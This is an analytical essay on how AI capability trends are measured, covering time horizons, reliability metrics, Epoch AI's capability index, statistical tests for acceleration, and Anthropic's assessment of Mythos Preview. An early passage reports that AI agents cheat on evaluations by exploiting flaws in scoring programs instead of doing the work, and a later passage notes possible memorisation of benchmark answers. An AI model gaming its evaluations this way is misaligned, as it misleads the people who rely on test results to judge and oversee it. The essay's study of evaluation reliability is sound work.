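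Multiplying the time a task takes a human by a given factor may not always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the data determine how difficulty rises with task length instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. It therefore rose much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within the flat range, a modest improvement could greatly lengthen a model's time horizon.

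Cheating has done the most to make these measurements unreliable. An agent may exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, so METR has people review suspicious runs. In a report covering February and March 2026, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate. In June, the estimated horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. METR didn't consider any of the three robust.

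METR responded in November 2026 with a new evaluation that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities still grew exponentially, but that models were weaker where the work called for judgement. When models designed AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on checkable software tasks may not carry over to work that calls for judgement.

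### A constant chance of failure

Why does success fall as tasks lengthen? In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple answer, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. This is the continuous version of the p^n rule, and it gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

A task as long as the 50% horizon h succeeds half the time, and one twice as long succeeds a quarter of the time. Setting the probability to 80% gives t = h × log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5, or about 0.32h. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon for every model. (Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe it as roughly four times shorter, but the formula gives 3.1.)

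METR fits the steepness of its curve to the data, whereas Ord's curve has a fixed shape, which makes it easier to test. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite. From that, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. The estimate later rose to 49 minutes on the enlarged suite, with an interval of 21 to 105, so 93 minutes can no longer be ruled out. However, all six ratios in the table are below 0.32. These are not six independent tests, since the models faced largely the same tasks, but they suggest that success declines more gradually than a single constant failure rate would imply.

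A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this pattern even if Ord is right about each task. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon for the whole set is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The hard tasks lower the 80% horizon, and the easy ones keep the success rate up on long tasks. The GPT-5 agent's results fit this explanation because it always solved some tasks and never solved others of similar length.

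The choice of curve matters more at higher success rates. Nobody has measured Mythos Preview's 99% horizon, but Ord's formula gives an estimate of 15 minutes, based on a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours. METR's curve, extended to 99%, gives between 3 and 4 minutes.

### Long calculations and puzzles

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues tested the idea of a constant failure rate more directly by giving models long tasks in which every step is equally easy. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named some of the words in every round and asked for a running total of their numbers. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps.

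Larger models kept the total right for many more rounds than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single round. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier rounds, models made more errors in later ones. Letting the models reason before answering largely fixed this, but making them larger didn't.

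If the failure rate climbs during a task, most failures come late, which pushes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon above 0.32. METR's ratios are below 0.32. The agents it tested may well become more error-prone after their own mistakes too, but differences between tasks seem to matter more in its data. The experiment also suggests that reliability could jump if a model learned to notice and repair its mistakes, because it could then complete much longer tasks without getting noticeably better at any single step.

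A few months earlier, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Above a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

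But all-or-nothing scoring can produce such a collapse without any sudden loss of ability. Solving a Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the work. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 77% of eight-disc puzzles, 36% of ten-disc puzzles and 2% of twelve-disc puzzles.

Lawsen's reply, also from 2025, criticised the test. Some of the larger Hanoi puzzles needed more moves than the models were allowed to write out. Some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, so the models could only fail. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could solve large Hanoi puzzles. Margondai and colleagues therefore treat the collapse as contested.

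The reply is decisive for the impossible puzzles but less so for the rest, because writing a program shows that a model knows the method, while the original experiment tested whether it could carry out the method by hand. The length limit also doesn't fully explain why models wrote less reasoning when they still had room. Together with the running-total experiment, the puzzle results look more like evidence of unreliable execution than of an inability to reason. An agent that can run its own program may avoid the problem altogether.

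### Waves or a rising tide

How steeply success declines with task length determines what progress looks like on a fixed set of tasks. If success drops sharply at some length, a slightly better model can suddenly handle a range of tasks that its predecessor failed. If the decline is gradual, the same improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call these patterns waves and tides in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*.

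MIT FutureTech had 41 language models attempt, in writing, more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the job gave the answers over 60,000 ratings and said how long the task would take a person. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

The MIT researchers fitted the same kind of curve as METR and found that success fell far less as tasks got longer. When a task took ten times as long, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fell by 0.27, compared with 1.08 in METR's data. A tenfold increase in length would thus cut a 50% success rate to 43% in the MIT data and to 25% in METR's. Newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount at every length. On tasks of an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about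 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

This looks like gradual improvement, and Mertens and colleagues checked several ways it could be an error. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed its slope. Mistakes in the workers' time estimates could flatten the curve, but the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of about 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The researchers think the kind of work is a more likely explanation, because METR's tasks have definite right answers and theirs often don't.

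The format of the tasks may matter more than their subject. In the MIT study, the slope for computing and mathematics jobs was −0.29, nearly the same as for all jobs together. The prompts for those tasks contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. Something that takes a person a day may require only one short text from the model, with few chances for an early mistake to ruin later work. METR's agents have to act over many steps, and a program checks the result. The MIT study is therefore good evidence of gradual progress on written answers that experienced workers accept, but much weaker evidence about long chains of dependent steps. It also leaves out any task for which GPT-4 had judged a time saving of at least 10% unlikely.

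Horizons from the two studies aren't comparable either. The horizon in the MIT data doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimates, although success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Near 50% success, a gain of about 2 points doubles the horizon on the MIT curve, compared with about 8 points on METR's. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

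### A specification for a reliability indicator

An indicator that avoids most of these problems would measure repeated runs and task length together, under rules that evaluators publish before testing a new model:

1. Use at least 100 tasks, divided into bands by human time, such as 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. Time several people on each task, including the long ones, and check the answer key. Even with 100 tasks, the margin of error on pass^8 can be as large as 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models don't count.

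2. Run each task at least ten times with the same harness and computing budget for the old and the new model. Publish the average score, pass^8 and the number of tasks the model solved always, sometimes and never. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages, also divides the all-attempts score by the average score, which would give GPT-4o about 0.41 on the original retail tasks. That ratio tends to rise with accuracy, so it can't replace the scores themselves.

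3. Report the success rate in each band before fitting any curve, then the 50% and 80% horizons with their intervals. If the suite has too few tasks near a horizon, give a lower bound instead of a number.

4. Repeat some of the runs with reworded instructions and faulty tools.

5. Count cheating as failure in the main result and publish the alternatives alongside it. If they differ by more than the claimed improvement, withhold the claim.

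6. Measure whole tasks from start to finish. Multiplying the success rates of separate components is safe only when there is evidence that they fail independently, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out. Anyone who claims 99% reliability needs about 300 clean runs on tasks drawn from the intended use.

7. Call the result a breakthrough in reliability only if pass^8 rises clearly above its earlier trend in several length bands, and does so again on new tasks at the old budget. A rise in pass@8 alone doesn't qualify, and neither does a longer 50% horizon if the 80% horizon stays on its earlier trend.

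## Testing capability trends for a change of pace

Evaluators need a long series of comparable scores to say that a measure has risen above its earlier trend. A single benchmark rarely provides one, because it tends to become too easy for models within one to three years, by Epoch AI's estimate. Researchers at Epoch AI therefore combined many benchmarks into one scale and looked for a change in the rate of improvement.

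### Joining many tests into one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. They then assume that a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ is the S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise as models improve. When the slope is high, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most questions to passing most of them.

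Evaluators observe only the scores, so a program has to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

An invented example with three models and two tests shows how the joining works.

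| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | 12% |
| Model Y | 88% | 50% |
| Model Z | not tested | 95% |

To fix the scale, we set test A's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. X's score of 73% on A is σ(1), so its capability is 1. Y's score of 88% is σ(2), so its capability is 2. Y scores 50% on test B, so B's difficulty is also 2. X is one unit below that and scores 12% on B, which is σ(−2), so B's slope must be 2. Z scores 95% on B, which is about σ(3). Dividing 3 by B's slope of 2 puts Z 1.5 units above B's difficulty, at 3.5. Z never took test A, but we can place it on the same scale because X and Y took both tests. The formula predicts that Z would score 97% on A.

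With real data, the program can find only an approximate solution, because each model's scores imply somewhat different levels of capability. Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, as the fixed point. One unit on their scale is worth about 24 points on the published index.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that describing a model by a single number is a simplification. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The method also takes one overall score from each benchmark, however many questions it has, so a benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice. If the field produces many mathematics and coding tests, the index will therefore lean towards those skills.

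### How soon a doubling would show

Nobody knows the true capability of real models, so Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated ones. In a typical setup, they generated 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years. Capability rose steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and added random noise.

They then estimated the capabilities again from the scores alone and fitted two joined straight lines to the record-setting models, letting the program choose the date of the bend. If the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeded a threshold, they counted an acceleration as detected. (Anthropic calculates a similar ratio for its own models.)

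With moderate noise and every model speeding up, a doubling of the pace was detectable within two to three months. Noise made the most difference. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Oddly, an eightfold acceleration was hardly quicker to detect than a doubling.

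The researchers also ran simulations in which progress did not speed up. The method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues did not mention these false alarms when they announced the paper on Epoch AI's website, where they wrote that they could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months.

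That omission matters a lot for anyone who wants to use the method as a warning system. If 10 periods out of 100 contain a real doubling and the method detects all 10, it will also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90. Fewer than one alarm in four will then be real. The paper is more careful than the announcement and recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

The simulations were also simpler than reality in two ways. Simulated models took random tests, whereas evaluators tend to run new models on new tests. The researchers also varied the noise and the size of the acceleration, but not the curve that links capability to scores. The 38% therefore accounts for random error, but not for errors from using the wrong curve or from tests changing over time.

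On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a ratio of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 for detecting an acceleration. The shortfall is far too small to mean much. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse scores from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the bend moved to the middle of 2024.

### The bend of April 2024

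The slope change that Epoch AI reported in the index itself came from a similar analysis. Of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, it used only the 17 that set a record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

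A line with a bend will always fit at least as well as a straight one because it has more freedom, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalise each extra parameter and for which lower values are better. The bent line had an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 for the straight line, and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. The gap in AIC corresponds to odds of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the bend. But with only 17 points, statisticians usually apply a small-sample correction to the AIC. With Epoch AI's own parameter counts, the correction cuts those odds to about 4 to 1, which is decent evidence but well short of proof.

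Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on resampled versions of the data to see how much the estimates varied. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

The slope before the bend is less certain than the slope after it. Only six records came before April 2024, and four of those fell within 14 weeks in late 2021 and early 2022. The other two were GPT-4, in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 by less than a point in February 2024. So some of the apparent acceleration is recovery from a nearly flat year. That year may look flat because GPT-4 was far ahead of its time, or because GPT-4's score, which has an uncertainty interval 18 points wide, is too high. Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't change its conclusions substantially.

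The date of the bend is also hard to explain if reasoning models caused the speed-up. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend, and even the late end of the interval falls before their release.

Developers may have already been using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they released reasoning models. Some observers suspect that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024 and was unusually good at programming, was trained this way.

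The method could also have produced the early date. Epoch AI required its two lines to meet at the bend, so the fit cannot include a jump. Suppose the record followed the slower line until September, jumped, and then followed the faster one. Extended backwards, the faster line would cross the slower one before the jump. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5, a jump of only 3 points in mid-September would put the crossing in early April. A jump of that size is quite plausible, since o1-mini was about 5 points above the previous trend on Epoch AI's later figures. nostalgebraist's breakdown by company, which traced the 2024 speed-up to OpenAI's models, also fits this account fairly well.

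A single uncertain score probably also contributed to the April date. In the data behind that date, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the record from 128.3 to 132.3 in May 2024, but its interval ran from 125 to 134. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, no model scored above 130 before o1-mini. The five-month gap is therefore weak evidence that the speed-up began without reasoning models.

### Eight curves and four measures

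Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves by how well they predict scores that weren't used to fit them, which is a harder test than fitting known scores. The simplest is a straight line. Another uses separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, which allows both a jump and a change of slope. A third is a line with at most one bend. The other five curve upwards smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

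The method is called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. It then added the next score, refitted the curves and made new predictions, repeating this through the series. The best curve was the one with the smallest average error over the six months after each cutoff, a period Epoch AI chose beforehand. A very flexible curve has no built-in advantage in this test, because it may fit the noise in the early scores and then predict the later ones badly.

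Epoch AI applied the test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. On the first three, the separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

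A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. If so, the speed-up is narrower than the ECI implies. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could easily have missed a real acceleration.

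The three measures that sped up are all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The mathematics index and the ECI share several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, so the three results are not independent. The winning curve also relies on hindsight, since a forecaster in June 2024 would not have known to start a new line for a kind of model that appeared that September.

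Epoch AI then checked how robust each result was by repeating the comparison with one score, or one block of days, left out at a time. It did not rule out any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these reruns. For each of the three measures, several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well as the winner, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the precise growth rate.

A few years of data can't establish whether progress sped up abruptly or gradually, as two invented series show. The first rises by 8 points a year until year 2, then by 15 points a year. The second is a quadratic curve fitted to the first five values of the first series, and its pace increases continuously.

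| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line with one bend | 0 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| Quadratic curve | 0.2 | 7.2 | 17.2 | 30.2 | 46.2 | 65.2 | 87.2 |

For the first four years the two stay within 1.2 points of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in most ECI scores. By year 6 they are 11 points apart. New records have been set since Epoch AI's analysis, and Epoch AI still reports a nearly straight rise. This counts somewhat against the curves that accelerate fastest.

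### Does capability have a y-axis?

All of these tests need an interval scale. In 2026, critics argued that nobody has such a scale for AI capability.

The problem is clearest with time horizons. Hardly anyone believes that the minor update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. But it was if each hour of METR's 50% horizon counts as the same amount of capability, because that horizon rose from 4.9 to 12.0 hours. On the 80% horizon, the update was about 40% as large as all earlier progress, which is still hard to accept.

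Taking logarithms gives a more sensible answer, though that doesn't make the logarithm the right scale. METR's time horizon for GPT-2, from 2019, was about two seconds, and Opus 4.5 is nearly 13 doublings above that. The step to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, or about a tenth of that distance. The choice of scale determines whether progress looks steady or explosive. Ho and colleagues found that a steady rise in their capability measure corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so the straight line on one chart and the steep curve on the other show largely the same data in different units.

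The size of a step on the ECI depends on the assumed S-curve. In the example with three models, the S-curve put Y one unit above X and Z 1.5 units above Y. Suppose scores instead rise in a straight line from 0% to 100%. On test B, Y is 38 percentage points above X, and Z is 45 points above Y, so the second step is only about 1.2 times the first. If the models came out six months apart, progress sped up by half under the S-curve but by less than a fifth under the straight line. Ho and colleagues tried such a straight line on the real data, and it predicted scores about as well as the S-curve.

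The critics consider this a lesser problem, because the broad upward trend would probably appear with any reasonable choice of curve. They worry more that the ECI uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark, varying only its position and steepness. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all fit the same shape. Without that assumption, the scores still show which models are better, but not by how much.

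The tests have also changed along with the models. Designers want tests that separate the best current models, and from 2024 onwards they produced many new benchmarks on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The critics estimate that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as high as older ones, or about twice as high when they remove a penalty in the fitting procedure that shrinks the slopes.

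This could create a bend in two ways. First, if the program underestimates the slope of a new benchmark, it will overestimate the gains of models that do well on it. For example, if it had put the slope of test B at 1.5 instead of 2, Z would have come out 2 units above Y instead of 1.5. Second, the new benchmarks may change what the index measures. If they make reasoning a larger part of "general capability", reasoning models will seem to have improved faster in general.

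METR's suite also joins two groups of tests, very short software tasks and much longer ones. The critics point out that progress speeds up roughly when models finish the short tasks and start on the long ones. By the p^n formula, a small improvement per step has a larger effect on the score for long tasks, so steady progress could look like acceleration as models move from one group to the other. If the critics are right, the 2024 bends in the ECI and in METR's horizons may both come from joining easier tests to harder ones, and the agreement between them is much weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

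WeirdML fits this account because it is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope and no bend, but it fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well. The timing doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because reasoning models and reasoning benchmarks arrived together. The critics also concede that reasoning may in fact matter more at higher levels of capability, in which case an index that shifts towards reasoning is tracking what people care about.

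### The case for the index, and how to check it

Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This is hard to test because it requires a way to judge impressiveness without the index. However, Epoch AI has evidence that the scale is not just an artifact of the tests it chose.

Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time removing a random selection of benchmarks. The median annual rise was 0.54 units, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. So no small group of benchmarks is responsible for the upward trend. However, this check tested the average pace, not the change in 2024, and the sharper benchmarks are still the more recent ones after a random selection is removed.

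The index also agrees well with METR's results. When Ho and colleagues used part of METR's data to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, capability explained 85% of the variation. Individual benchmarks with enough data typically explained 62%. This suggests that the index captures something broader than any one test, though the two measures could also agree because they share a distortion.

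Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular tests. They compared benchmarks that AI companies had publicly reported with ones they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Deliberate tuning therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the trend. The critics' argument doesn't depend on deliberate tuning, though, because benchmark designers can produce the same effect by writing tests that suit the latest models.

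Several further checks came out of the debate over the y-axis:

- Refit the index with other curves and see whether the 2024 bend survives. The comparison of the S-curve with a straight line is a start, but it covered how well each predicted scores, not whether each produced a bend.

- Score each model only on benchmarks older than the model, which excludes tests that designers wrote with such models in mind. The drawback is that strong models are close to the ceiling on old tests. In the three-model example, Z would score 97% on test A, and a model half a unit better would score 98%.

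- Let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before it and models released after it.

- Use only benchmarks with similar slopes, or only those that span the period around the bend. Either choice leaves less data, so a real bend would be harder to see.

- Simulate steady progress on benchmarks whose curves differ slightly in shape, and count how often a false bend appears.

The simulation is probably the most informative of these, because it would measure the error that the original false-alarm rate left out. If small differences in shape often produced an apparent doubling, the 2024 bend would be weak evidence of a real change. But if a false bend required much larger distortions than real benchmarks show, the critics' explanation would be much less plausible.

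The critics expect the speed-up to still appear under a different curve, and to be only slightly smaller on older benchmarks. They wouldn't take either result as proof of a real acceleration, since an index of benchmark scores could still measure capability unevenly. But they accept that it would be strong evidence against a real acceleration if the speed-up disappeared under a different reasonable curve.

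## Judging a single model against trends and forecasts

Several new records are needed to show that a trend has changed, but a developer has to judge a new model before any later ones exist. Anthropic had to do this with Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. Because the model was so good at breaking into software, Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in important programs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, introduced a quick way to compare a new model with the company's earlier ones.

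### The slope ratio

Anthropic's own version of the ECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so the scores don't match Epoch AI's. Like Ho and colleagues, Anthropic fits two joined straight lines to the record-setting models, using only its own, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

The result depends heavily on where the second line starts. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With it at Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of about 4.3.

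How much progress appears to speed up with a new model depends on which earlier model it is compared with and when it is released. Suppose a company's models have been improving by 1 point a month. It releases model A at 0 points, model B three months later at 3 points, and model C two months after that at 10 points, which is 5 above the trend. Measured from B, the company gained 7 points in two months, or 3.5 times the old pace. Measured from A, it gained 10 points in five months, or twice the old pace. If the company had held C back for another two months, the pace measured from B would have been 1.75 times the old one.

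Neither ratio shows whether the pace has changed permanently. If the models after C go back to gaining 1 point a month, the gain since B a year later will be 19 points in 14 months, a ratio of about 1.4. The ratio will keep falling towards 1.

Anthropic repeated the calculation without some groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index using only the data available at each earlier release date, to see whether every model had looked like a break when it was new. The bend remained, but its size varied considerably. Few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

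Anthropic uses the ratio mainly to rule out acceleration from AI assistance, reasoning that if progress in capabilities hasn't sped up, AI assistance can't have sped it up. That is mostly right, although AI assistance could offset a slowdown in human research and leave the trend straight.

### Had AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

If the ratio rises, Anthropic has to find out why. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI dramatically speeds up AI research, roughly enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed this threshold, and gave four reasons why the bend didn't mean AI had doubled the pace.

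The most direct reason is that people made the advances. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and concluded that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. Outsiders can't check this because the details are secret, and Anthropic acknowledges that this is the reason it can least support in public, though it gave external reviewers more detail. Interviews can also mislead. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a METR study found programmers greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up. Unless the staff wanted credit for the ideas, this suggests they were more likely to exaggerate AI's help than to overlook it, which may strengthen Anthropic's conclusion.

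Anthropic also followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Outsiders can't check these cases either, and Anthropic admits to some selection bias, since it looked into only positive claims.

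Another reason is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, whereas the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview can do for its successors. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that the earlier models gave little help. It mostly postpones the question until later releases.

The remaining reason is one that outsiders can partly test. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power to try out ideas, so overall progress speeds up by less. A simple way to express this is:

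overall speed-up = (productivity gain)^e

The exponent e measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Anthropic thinks that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it observed. That implies an e of 0.19, so a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3. Todd assumes that a 1.6-fold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.2, which implies an e of 0.39. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, and a sixfold gain would double the pace. Mythos Preview falls short of doubling the pace on both estimates, but it comes much closer on Todd's.

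We can use the same formula to test whether AI could have produced the bend. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers reported in February that Opus 4.6 had made them a median of two times as productive. With these two values of e, that gain would have made progress 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast, well below the lowest slope ratio. Self-reported productivity is poor data, but the reports would change this conclusion only if they greatly understated the gain, and they probably overstate it.

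Anthropic based its decision mainly on a different judgement, that Mythos Preview didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its harness. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

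### A larger model, a research advance or a new pace

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted the new model was weaker. Anthropic compared both models with a straight line through its earlier records, which had risen by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the earlier pace.

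Mythos Preview may have been above the trend because of its size. It cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times as large. An unusually big training run would bring forward gains that Anthropic would otherwise have made later, and Anthropic couldn't keep increasing size at that rate. Opus 4.7 was on the old trend line, which Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also reads as a sign that Mythos Preview was above it because of its size.

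Anthropic attributes the gain to a research advance. This is compatible with an explanation based on model size, since an advance might have made a larger model worth training. But if the advance had worked equally well at every size, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless its training began too early to use it.

If the pace had changed permanently, the gap between new models and the old trend line should have kept growing. Anthropic's later system cards suggest it didn't.

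| Model | Date in 2026 | Score on Anthropic's index (95% interval) | Position relative to the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May | – | On it |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | Above, by about as much as Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | Above |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) | Not stated |

When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its models were improving at a roughly constant rate and not speeding up further. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as the previous record, which is what a level shift would produce. By July, Opus 5 had become the first Opus model above the trend line. Anthropic didn't treat this as a further change of slope, though it called the evidence inconclusive. Opus 5's result suggests that model size doesn't fully explain the gains, because whatever had lifted the Mythos models had now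 lifted an Opus model too. That could be the research advance, or Anthropic might have used a Mythos model to help train Opus 5.

Mythos 5.1 is harder to reconcile with a faster pace. Anthropic rated it comparable to Mythos 5, which had been released almost three months earlier. The old trend line would have risen about 3 points in that time, so the lead over it had probably shrunk. This is the best evidence that Mythos Preview was a level shift on this index rather than the start of a lasting slope change. It isn't conclusive, because the intervals are 8 to 11 points wide, Anthropic refits the index for each report, and a shortage of hard benchmarks can hide improvement among the strongest models.

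The slope ratio won't reflect such a plateau until a model sets a clear new record, because Anthropic calculates it only from models that advance the frontier. Anthropic left out Opus 5 because that model's lead over Mythos 5 was too small to be meaningful. Meanwhile, Anthropic had become less confident that AI wasn't speeding up its research. It cited early signs of potential acceleration and said that models had become too capable for most of its research tests.

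### Anthropic's trend and the industry's

Mythos Preview may be much less than five months ahead of the industry's trend, even though it is five months ahead of Anthropic's own. The essay *How good is Mythos?* used Epoch AI's code and the benchmark results that Anthropic had published to estimate the model's score on the public ECI at about 160.4. That is one month ahead of the trend across companies, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one flawed coding benchmark with a better one and adding a few others raised the lead to two months. There is some concern that the model had memorised answers to the new coding benchmark, and removing it lowered the score by 0.9 points.

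The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale. Todd reports that this put Mythos Preview at about 161, roughly on trend, and that this figure is probably still slightly too high. Naam's conversion uses the same data as Anthropic's chart, so it isn't independent evidence about the model's ability. It mainly shows how much the conclusion depends on the comparison group.

Much of the difference comes from Anthropic catching up with the field. Opus 4.6 had scored 155.2 on the public index, about 2 points below Epoch AI's later trend line, or nearly two months behind. Anthropic could therefore gain several months on its own record while moving only one or two months ahead of the field. The mix of tests may explain some of the rest. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics for the strongest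 models.

Zvi prefers to compare Claude models only with each other, which avoids differences in how companies train and release models. This works better for judging whether Anthropic sped up, but the industry record is better for judging whether AI progress as a whole did.

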